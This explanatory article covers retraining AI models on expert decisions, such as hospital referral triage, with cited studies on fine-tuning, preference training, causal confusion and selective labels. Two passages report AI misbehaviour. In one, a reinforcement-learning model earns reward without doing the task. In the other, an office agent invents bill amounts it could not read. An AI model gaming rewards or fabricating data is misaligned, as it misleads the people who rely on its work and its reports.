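# Retraining AI models on how human experts handle the same cases

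## How a model is retrained on expert decisions

Retraining on expert decisions means updating an AI model with records of how experienced people handled the same kind of case. A hospital may use its doctors' judgments of urgency, and a company may use the replies its best support staff send. Cases and rules change, so organisations repeat the training periodically with newer records.

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the program on many examples, comparing each output with the recorded answer (the label), and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Most recent work uses language models, which read a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one).

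In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained language models on 41,332 police stops from 2012 to 2023. The input was the officer's written account of the stop, and the label was an attorney's view of whether the stop was legal. Their best model identifies illegal stops with over 90% accuracy, and reaches 95% on the 85% of cases where it is most confident. Because attorneys supplied the labels, these figures measure agreement with attorneys, and a court might have ruled differently.

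In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge down as if-then rules. This was slow and captured only what the specialists could put into words. Psychologists had already begun fitting simple statistical formulas to a person's past decisions about cases to predict the next ones. Fine-tuned language models also learn from past decisions, but they can read the free text of a case, while the older formulas needed a handful of numbers. The standard method for fine-tuning them goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its three stages. First, the model imitated about 10,000 mostly human-written answers. Next, a second model learned from people's comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model with reinforcement learning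 on 31,000 prompts.

### The retraining cycle

In a hypothetical hospital, a model reads general practitioners' letters referring patients to specialists and sorts each letter as urgent or routine. A specialist makes the final decision, and every quarter the hospital retrains the model on these decisions.

*Artificial intelligence in medical referrals triage based on Clinical Prioritization Criteria* describes how a central hub in Queensland, Australia, passes referral letters to specialty departments, which sort them by whether the patient should get an appointment within one month, three months or a year. Automated sorting has mostly been confined to research. In *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) found ten studies up to February 2024 that compared language-processing programs with human sorting of referrals. Only one of the programs,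 in Chile, was running in a live hospital, where staff could use it to correct human misclassifications.

In one round at the invented hospital, specialists mark the letters that arrive over a quarter. The hospital's system stores each letter with the specialist's decision and perhaps a note of the reason. At the end of the quarter, engineers hold some of the stored cases out of training and use the rest to adjust the current model's weights. They then run the old and new versions on the held-out cases. If the new version agrees with the specialists more often and makes no new dangerous errors, it handles the next quarter's letters.

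*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of such a cycle in Airbnb's customer support, with 40 support staff and more than 5,000 cases. The staff saw two drafted replies to each customer. They marked which was better, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the documents the system had drawn on, and flagged anything missing. Human reviewers and a language model checked these records against what the staff had sent. Filters then removed the doubtful examples, including about a third of those meant for the model that writes replies. Airbnb trained new models on the remaining examples, tested them, and put them into service. Each update took weeks, compared with three months under the company's older process, in which annotators worked through logged conversations in spreadsheets.

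The models also improved, though by less than the schedule did. A score for factual accuracy and adherence to policy was 0.851 before fine-tuning, 0.868 after fine-tuning on the older kind of record and 0.882 after fine-tuning on the new kind. So about half the gain came from training on human judgments, however the company gathered them. The test cases also came from the new process, which may favour the models trained on it. A mixture of old and new records gave better document search than new records alone, even on recent cases, so training the hospital's model only on the last quarter's letters would probably be a mistake.

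Instead of retraining the model, the hospital could write its policy into the prompt, the instructions that the model reads with every letter. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) had 23 models sort twenty constructed letters into five levels of urgency, and scored them against the consensus of four rheumatologists. With a bare instruction, larger models did better. With a prompt that spelled out the policy and named typical conditions for most levels, the smaller ones largely caught up, and the variance in accuracy between models fell about fivefold. The best models matched the consensus on 18 of the 20 letters, but the test was small, and on eight of the letters Roberts accepted either of two adjacent levels. Still, the result suggests writing down first what the specialists can state, then retraining for what remains. A prompt can include only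 the policy that somebody has managed to put into words, which was also the problem with expert systems. Records of decisions can also reflect policy that nobody has stated.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is the plainest way to adjust the weights. Write *x* for the case, *y* for the expert's recorded answer, and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that answer when it reads that case. Over *N* cases, fine-tuning looks for weights that make this quantity, the loss, small:

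$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose a specialist marked a letter urgent and the model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.3. The letter then adds 1.20 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the letter adds only 0.51. A confident mistake adds much more. If the model had given "urgent" a probability of 0.01, the letter would add 4.61. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to one, raising the probability of "urgent" lowers the probability of "routine". The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and training raises these probabilities for the tokens in the expert's text.

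The formula doesn't account for good answers other than the expert's. This hardly matters for a one-word answer like "urgent", but it does for a page of reasoning. In *RASFT*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection about worked solutions, because a problem can often be solved in several valid ways and the record holds only one. When they fine-tuned a small model on expert solutions to mathematics problems, its score rose from 23.2 to 40.7 on one benchmark but fell from 13.2 to 10.3 on another, made up of olympiad problems.

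In preference training, the model gets two answers to the same case, one of which an expert preferred, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Lambert explains that this works on whole answers, whereas fine-tuning works token by token, and that it also teaches the model what to avoid. The older form first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences; direct preference optimization doesn't need one. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested the direct method on a task close to the referral task, classifying patient messages that one physician had marked urgent or nonurgent. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Llama 3 scored 0.81 before further training, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.91 when preference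 training was added. Mistral scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85 at the same stages. Both models are small by present standards. With two categories, the rejected answer is always the other one, so the physician supplied no extra information for the pairs, and any gain came from using the same labels differently. Preference training improved urgency classification for only one of the two models, but it helped both on a companion question, whether a physician or an assistant should reply.

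In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a case instead of copying a text. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. In the hospital, the model might write out its own reasoning before it sorts a letter, and receive a reward whenever its category matches the specialist's. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of many such runs, describes two ways this goes wrong. In one run, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every attempt failed, so training had no better attempts to reinforce. Practitioners usually fine-tune first to avoid this. In another run, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the model had found ways to earn the reward without doing the task.

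### Decision, reasons and steps

A specialist who marks a letter "urgent" has reasons for the decision and takes steps to reach it, such as opening a blood result or telephoning the practice. A model can make the same decision without matching those reasons or steps.

Suppose a general practitioner writes about a seventy-year-old woman with a new headache, pain in the jaw when she chews, and a spell of blurred vision. The specialist looks up her blood tests, rings the practice to ask whether she has started steroids, and marks the letter urgent because her symptoms together suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The model also marks the letter urgent, but it does so without either check and because the letter contains the phrase "I would be grateful for an early appointment", which in past records appeared mostly in letters marked urgent. A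 test that compares decisions would count this as a success, even though the model would mark the same letter routine if that phrase were removed.

Fine-tuning on decisions has no way to prevent this. The formula contains only the letter and the label, so learning any pattern that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would recognise the pattern as a reason. Adding the specialist's steps to the record gives the model more to imitate, but as Verma notes, copying an expert's path does not teach a model why the path was good. An organisation may reasonably accept that for a while, since the shortcut keeps working if next quarter's letters resemble last quarter's. It fails when the letters change, for instance when practices adopt a new template that drops the courtesies, and it is no help to anyone who asks the model to justify a decision.

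Models can get the answer right on different grounds from a doctor's. In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 physician trainees mark which sentences of a patient's case mattered for answering an exam question, and compared their marks on 1,300 questions with the sentences that four models relied on or named as relevant. Agreement with the trainees ranged from 44.9% of the sentences for one model to 65.9% for another. Some models relied on an extreme laboratory value that had no bearing on the question. These are older models, and trainees are not specialists, so a sentence they consider unnecessary may still carry information. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two senior physicians read 200 runs of a diagnostic model that had all ended in an accepted diagnosis. They scored 72% of the runs 4 or 5 for weighing evidence and revising the diagnosis as new findings came in. In the other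 28%, the handling of evidence fell short of good even though the diagnosis was acceptable.

Errors in a model's steps can also go unnoticed, because ordinary accuracy scoring counts a lucky early guess as correct. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,050 cases one finding at a time and let them answer or wait. The small model Qwen3-8B answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases, and a far larger model from the same family did so in about half. Making models wait until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy on the cases they had rushed by 30 to 48 percentage points, so in this setting the steps directly affected the decision. Other AI models, not clinicians, judged when the evidence was sufficient, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the results.

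A model can also follow an expert's broad steps and still fail at the task. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 professionals and four AI agents doing 16 office tasks. People and agents shared 83% of their broad steps, almost always in the same order, but the agents succeeded far less often. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and entered them in the spreadsheet. It had still followed the human procedure if the steps are described only as "extract the data, then build the table". Whether a model matches an expert's steps therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

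Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* presents FLAME, a tool for programmes that divert offenders from prison. In an attempt to train a language model on experts' reasons, the researchers drew up 40 templates of reasoning from expert input, had the model generate 3,000 training cases from them, and fine-tuned it on those cases. FLAME predicted the risk of reoffending with about 75% accuracy, compared with 45–60% for conventional methods. This is evidence that the templates helped with prediction, but it doesn't show how often a case manager would have given the same reasons for the same person.

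## Making sure the model and the expert face the same case

The specialist who rang the practice to ask about steroids used more than the letter to decide, but the hospital's system stored only the letter and the word "urgent". A model trained on that record has to reach the same decision from the letter alone.

As before, *x* is the case as the model receives it and *y* is the expert's answer. Let *z* be whatever else the expert had. The model and the expert face the same case if the model receives the information the expert acted on. The model doesn't need everything the expert saw. For example, a specialist may know the referring doctor without that affecting the decision. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on programs that imitate a better-informed teacher, gives a condition under which exact imitation is possible: given what the student observes, the teacher's action must not depend on anything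 else the teacher observes. In symbols, *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) for every *z* that occurs with that *x*.

### What a model learns when information is missing

Suppose the hospital has 100 letters that each describe an older patient with a new headache, in nearly the same words. Specialists phone half of the patients and ask about their eyesight.

| What the specialist had besides the letter (*z*) | Letters | Marked urgent |
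|---|---|---|
| A call, in which the patient reported disturbed vision | 20 | 20 |
| A call, in which the patient reported normal vision | 30 | 0 |
| No call | 50 | 0 |

Nothing in the letters separates the three groups. The fine-tuning loss is therefore smallest when the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.2, the share of urgent labels. The average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.64 at 0.05. In general, a model trained on *x* alone learns an average over *z*:

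$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here that is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved the same result for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions.

If the hospital uses the more probable category, the model marks all 100 letters routine. It agrees with the specialists 80% of the time and misses every urgent patient. If the hospital treats a probability of 0.2 as urgent, the model marks all 100 urgent, 80 of them wrongly. More letters of this kind wouldn't help, because the model would still estimate a probability of 0.2.

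Sometimes the best action for someone without *z* is one that the expert never takes. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, the first of four doors opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three gives a reward of 2, the other two give a penalty of 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door with the reward of 2, so a program that imitates the expert picks among those three at random and averages −0.67. It would do better to learn the code, but the expert never demonstrates that. At the hospital, asking somebody to telephone the patient is equivalent to using the code. Specialists make the call themselves and then write "urgent" or "routine", so "telephone first" never appears as a label.

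### Cues that stand in for the missing information

A model may find a trace of *z* elsewhere in the record. Suppose each stored file has a field for whether the specialist made a call. In the table, 20 of the 50 patients who got a call were urgent and none of the others were. A model that reads the field gives a probability of urgency of 0.4 to patients who got a call and 0 to the rest, and its average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.34. Held-out cases from the same records would show the same improvement. In use, however, the model reads each letter before anyone has telephoned, so the field is always empty and the model gives every letter a probability of urgency near 0.

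This is an instance of causal confusion, in which a model mistakes something that only accompanies or follows a decision for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on, and fails on the road. The images also show pedestrians through the windscreen, and a model that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for them. An organisation therefore has to give the model the information the expert used and keep traces of the expert's decision out of the input.

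In their main experiment, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations of five control tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which usually resembles the next one. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When they performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play. The paper also reprints results from an earlier driving experiment. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the held-out data better than one that didn't, yet it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

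Held-out cases can't reveal this fault, because they also come from the expert and the misleading cue still works there. The paper's remedy was to train one network that can run on any subset of the inputs, then look for the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. On the two simplest tasks, the search took tens of trial runs. Expert queries didn't work for the video games.

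Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They kept a robot's main model fixed and trained a small module to correct it, using the difference between the model's action and a human operator's at moments when the operator took over. They prove that if the module also receives the main model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of examples, so they left that input out. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. Guo and colleagues could identify the harmful input in advance, but a hospital would have to check each field in its records to find those that staff fill in during or after the decision.

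### Statements with no basis in the input

When the label is text, missing information can also teach a model to make things up. Radiologists compare a new X-ray with earlier ones and write phrases such as "new from prior exam". Ramesh (2022) explained in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* that models trained on these reports learn to refer to earlier examinations that don't exist. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of a model's reports cited earlier reports that it had never received. After the researchers deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and trained again, the false references fell by 99.8%, but a score for clinical accuracy also dropped by 4.0%.

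Deleting comparisons with earlier images loses information that is useful when those images exist. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model the earlier studies and the reason for the scan during training. They then tested it without any of this context and counted reports with words such as "new", "stable" or "worsened". The share of reports with such words in the concluding section fell from 43.8% to 25.8%. The word list is a crude measure, but the model had apparently learned, in part, to make comparisons only when it had something to compare.

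Hospital discharge summaries have the same problem. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* that doctors include facts that nobody documented, that somebody documented elsewhere, or that changed just before discharge. Two annotators marked every unsupported or wrong statement in 100 doctor-written summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on either the original or the cleaned versions. On 20 new patients, the model produced 2.60 such statements per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned versions, without leaving out more key facts. The doctors' unsupported statements were therefore one cause of the model's fabrications, though clearly not the only one.

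Fine-tuning a model on clinicians' summaries can make it less accurate than prompting alone. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Llama model that was prompted but not fine-tuned to the same model fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries. With fine-tuning, unsupported or wrong statements rose from 29 to 57, and invented procedures from 2 to 11. Clinicians also rated the fine-tuned model's summaries as more fluent, so a reader who judges by the prose would pick the less accurate model.

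Experts' texts can also contain general facts that the model didn't learn in its original training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of training on such facts, using factual questions with no document to consult. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2 many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm while it had learned only a few. As it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. When the set contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

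Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a set where half the facts were unknown. The early-stopped model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, the replacement reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22, but also reduced right answers from 43 to about 36.

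Later experiments confirm the effect but suggest a different cause. Gekhman and colleagues thought it likely that the model learns a habit of answering without a basis. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues again found a loss of about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known, and no loss when the training set held only known facts. They also found that teaching models about a million invented places with names like real ones, such as "Bergadena", lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while using random codes as names lowered it by at most 4. A habit of guessing should have done equal harm in both conditions, so new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier outputs cut the loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Repeating old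 material during fine-tuning is less effective, and only partly prevented the loss in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025).

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts therefore increases fabrication, at least in the fairly small or old models used in these experiments. Interference is the better-supported explanation for factual questions, but it doesn't explain the invented X-ray comparisons. Those almost disappeared when researchers deleted such comparisons from the labels, which suggests that the model had learned to write what radiologists write. An organisation that trains on experts' texts would need to check them against the model's input even if it uses a method that protects old knowledge.

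### Cases the expert never sees

Experts often see, test or escalate only some cases, and the training set omits the rest. This is called the selective labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes it at child-abuse hotlines, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The agency learns what an investigation would lead to only if it carries one out. Experts' own decisions can also be missing for some cases. If staff at the invented hospital settle the clear letters themselves and forward the doubtful ones to specialists, the specialists' labels cover only the doubtful letters.

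How much this matters depends on how the staff choose which letters to forward. If they go only by the letter, the specialists' labels are still right for the kinds of letter the specialists see, but the model has few examples of other kinds. If the staff also use other information, such as a worried phone call from the practice, forwarded letters will be urgent more often than identically worded letters that weren't forwarded, and the model will overestimate urgency. The usual correction gives more weight to the kinds of case that experts rarely see. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this fails when experts always screen out a certain kind of case, because there are then no examples of it to weight.

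Selection also distorts performance estimates for a model already in use. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In a simulation, their model's true AUROC was 0.84, but the estimate was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have labels and 0.91 when easy cases were.

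Corbin and colleagues then trained three models on Stanford patient records to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, so that doctors could be advised against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the predictable tests disappear from the records and the hard-to-predict ones remain. When they simulated this on tests from 2020, AUROC appeared to fall by up to 20%, although the models were as good as before. A monitoring team could mistake this for decay and withdraw a model that still worked. The simulation removed every test that triggered an alert, but real doctors ignore some alerts, so the false drop would probably be smaller in practice. At the invented hospital, the score could likewise fall from one quarter to the next just because staff had begun to forward harder letters.

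Their solution is to withhold a small random share of the alerts, for example 5%. Doctors then order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05) to stand for the tests that the other alerts prevented. On average, the weighted estimates matched the true performance at every setting they tried. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate noisier, because it rests on fewer cases with larger weights.

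### Hard examples

Suppose a specialist marks a letter routine, and two days later an alarming blood result arrives and a clerk adds it to the file. If engineers export the file at the end of the quarter, the model learns that letters with alarming results are routine. By definition, *x* is the record as it stood when the specialist decided, but that record can be hard to recover because many systems keep only the latest version.

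Giving the model and the expert the same case is harder when the expert examines the patient in person. No record holds everything a doctor sees and feels, and a doctor who writes down the findings after forming a view may select the ones that support it. A model that reads such a note receives part of the answer along with the case. This is acceptable if the model will suggest a next step after the doctor has written the note. If the model has to act before the examination, it can't learn to make the doctor's decision from these records, but it might learn which patients need an examination.

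An expert who knows a client's history may not be able to list what matters in it. A social worker who has visited a family for six years will read "missed two appointments" differently from a stranger. One way to test whether the history matters is to have colleagues who have never met the family decide the case from the written record. If they agree with the social worker as often as they agree with one another, the record probably contains the information needed for the decision. The test requires many cases, because experts with identical information also disagree.

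### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to store what was on the expert's screen at the moment of decision. The organisation has to change its software and keep extra copies of sensitive records, and the stored screen still leaves out telephone calls and memories. A box where experts note anything they learned elsewhere would recover some of this and take a few seconds per case. But the model also needs the extra information when it is in use. Kang and colleagues found that context raised one model's score for clinical content by about three points on their test set when it was supplied in both training and use, and by less than one point when it was supplied in only one of them. So a hospital that trains a model on the content of telephone calls must make the calls before the model reads the letter, which may take up most of the time that the model was supposed to save.

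A second remedy is to ask experts to decide from the model's inputs alone. Specialists given only the 100 headache letters, and no telephone, could answer "can't tell without a call", and the model could learn that answer. In simulated navigation tasks, Weihs and colleagues found that a program learned more from teachers whose view was closer to its own. Experts would need to give these answers in extra sessions, because nobody should set a real patient's priority without being free to telephone. The answers will also be less accurate than informed ones. For texts, the equivalent is to remove whatever the input doesn't support, which is slow. Hegselmann's two annotators each spent 70 hours on 200 summaries.

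The remedy for selective labels is to send experts a random sample of the routine cases. Suppose the hospital's staff settle 9,000 letters in a quarter and specialists read a random 2% of them, or 180, so that each letter in the sample represents 50. If the specialists mark three as urgent, the hospital can estimate that about 150 of the 9,000 were urgent, though one more or one fewer in the sample would change the estimate by 50. Because nearly all of the 180 letters will be routine, an organisation that selects cases to save expert time will be tempted to drop the sample first. It would then have no estimate of how many urgent letters its staff have settled as routine.

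## Collecting decisions and corrections from experts

All these remedies rely on a specialist's answer being worth copying. Before collecting anything, an organisation has to decide whose answers to record, in what form, and on which cases.

### Who counts as an expert

Qualifications and years of practice are the usual tests of expertise, because they are easy to check on a CV. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a review in which six of eight radiology studies defined experts only by professional level, years of experience or both. The paper warns that skill in one area of radiology need not carry over to another, so even "consultant radiologist" may be too broad a category when choosing experts to train a model that reads only mammograms.

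The evidence on both tests is mixed. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, health workers with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, and years of work made no significant difference. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found that title, employer and age had no clear effect on how accurately 76 people answered questions about natural resources. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* found that graders of a dried fruit used in Chinese medicine became more accurate and consistent with longer careers, but that their education didn't matter.

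Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), offer an explanation for this pattern. Klein had studied the successes of fire commanders and Kahneman the errors of confident professionals, and they agreed that experience produces skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back, because the early signs are real and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found skill in livestock judges, chess masters and grain inspectors, whom the fruit graders resemble, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors.

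Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An organisation should therefore ask whether a person is an expert at the decision it wants to record. At the invented hospital, a specialist who marks a letter urgent sees the patient within weeks and learns whether the case was urgent. If the specialist marks it routine and the patient later goes to another hospital's emergency department, the specialist may never hear of it. Over years of sorting letters, specialists would then learn more about their false alarms than about the patients they missed.

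Colleagues' opinions are a weak guide to accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 life-science professionals in six workshops to rate how well each person would do on a test, then gave them five to ten factual questions with known answers. The ratings correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84), but did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any workshop. Most of the correlations with accuracy were slightly positive, so there may be a modest link that groups of 13 to 25 were too small to reveal. After discussion, the average of a group's answers was about as accurate as its most highly rated member's answers, or more accurate.

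Another possible test is whether people agree with their peers, though people who share a wrong rule also agree. In *The assessment of fundus image quality labeling reliability among graders*, graders sorted photographs of the back of the eye by quality. Their agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.59 among graders with medical training and 0.55 among those without, so agreement alone would hardly have separated the two groups.

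The most direct way to test candidate experts is to give them past cases with known answers. The test needs many cases, because a person who is right 80% of the time will usually score from 13 to 19 out of 20. It can also mislead when the expert influences the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose predictions of which patients would develop typhoid were often right because he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

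Confidence is harder to interpret. It predicted accuracy in the wound study, but Kahneman and Klein conclude that it is unreliable in general because people can't tell whether a strong intuition comes from skill.

The choice of expert also affects the trained model. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* trained the same model on two sets of labels to separate normal from abnormal scans. The model's F1 score was 0.90 with labels from a neuroradiologist and 0.76 with labels from a physician who wasn't a radiologist.

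Organisations without enough experts of their own can buy labels, but the sellers use the word "expert" loosely. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). One of its advertisements, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour and calls everyone on the project an expert. Applicants need a recent or unfinished master's degree, or a bachelor's degree and two to three years' experience. They submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid test. Other roles require more, and pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that on 4 December 2026 the typical advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. To find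 out how good the labels are, a buyer would have to test the labellers on cases like its own.

### Four kinds of record

An expert's decision can enter the training set in four forms.

| Record | What it conveys | What it leaves unknown | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from scratch | The expert's answer | How close other answers came | Fine-tuning |
| Correction of the model's draft | A better answer, a worse one, and the distance between them | Whether the expert checked the parts left unchanged | Fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning |
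| Choice between two answers | Which answer is better | Whether either is good | Preference training |
| Decision logged in ordinary work | What the expert did when it mattered | What else the expert knew | Fine-tuning, after cleaning |

The time it takes to label a case from scratch depends on the task. The graders of eye photographs took about two to four seconds per photograph. In *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, experts took a median of 602 seconds to mark the relevant region of a medical scan point by point.

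When those experts corrected a model's draft instead, the median fell to 69 seconds. Savings varied in other studies. Correction took 78% less time than labelling from scratch in *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), and 23% less in a video task in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025). In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators who marked the meaning of sentences saved little time. They accepted 6.6% of the drafts unchanged and rejected 19.7%.

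Drafts improve if the organisation retrains the model on the corrections. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) did this over nine rounds with a program that analyses the grammar of medieval Latin. Time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, and the share of words that needed a change fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, where it stayed from the fifth round on. Retraining could not eliminate some of the remaining changes, because the Latin allows more than one analysis. Part of the gain in speed may have come from practice. The graders of eye photographs also got faster without drafts, taking 263 seconds over their first 50 images and 196 over their last 50.

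Correcting a model's output can take less time than starting from scratch without teaching the model more per hour. In one study reviewed in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), two annotators spent equal time correcting a model's outlines in images and outlining images in full. Measurements by the resulting models explained 80% and 75% of the variation in the true values, respectively, a difference that could be chance. Corrections are also ambiguous where the expert changed nothing. A specialist who changes "routine" to "urgent" but leaves the model's summary of the letter alone may have agreed with the summary or never read it. Seeing the model's draft may also have shifted the specialist's judgment towards it.

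A single correction can still support several kinds of training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Fine-tuning can use the user's edited version as the answer to imitate, and preference training can use the user's preference for that version over the model's draft. Reinforcement learning can train the model to reduce the amount of editing.

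Fine-tuning works badly when users repair only part of a draft, because the model then imitates half-repaired text. Let γ be the smallest chance that an edit produces the best possible answer. Under their assumptions about how users edit, Misra and colleagues prove that

$$\text{distance from ideal after editing} \le (1-\gamma) \times \text{distance before editing}$$

where distance is the difference between two probability distributions over texts. If γ is 0.2, up to 80% of the gap may remain after editing. A model that imitates the edited texts perfectly would inherit that gap, however many examples it had. Preference training only needs the edit to be an improvement.

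They tested this with a language model playing a user with hidden style preferences. One version of the user fixed everything it disliked, and the other fixed only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, as a fraction of the length of the model's text.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
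|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, fine-tuning on partial edits barely improved the summaries. Preference training worked better for emails, but when the edits were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training did. Models with preference training also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two methods produced by far the best summaries, but not the best emails. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning to reduce the amount of editing needed, because they found it hard to implement. Real users may also edit less predictably than a language model does.

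Comparisons are quick when the expert can take in the items at a glance. In *Efficient labelling for efficient deep learning*, clinicians spent five hours on each of two ways of labelling 3,323 heart images by their position in the heart. Labelling one image at a time gave 3,323 labels, and ranking several at once gave 44,097 pairwise comparisons. The number of comparisons overstates the gain, because ranking ten images produces 45 pairs without requiring 45 separate judgments. The clinicians were also comparing different cases. In preference training, the expert compares two answers to the same case, which takes longer when the answers are long because the expert has to read both.

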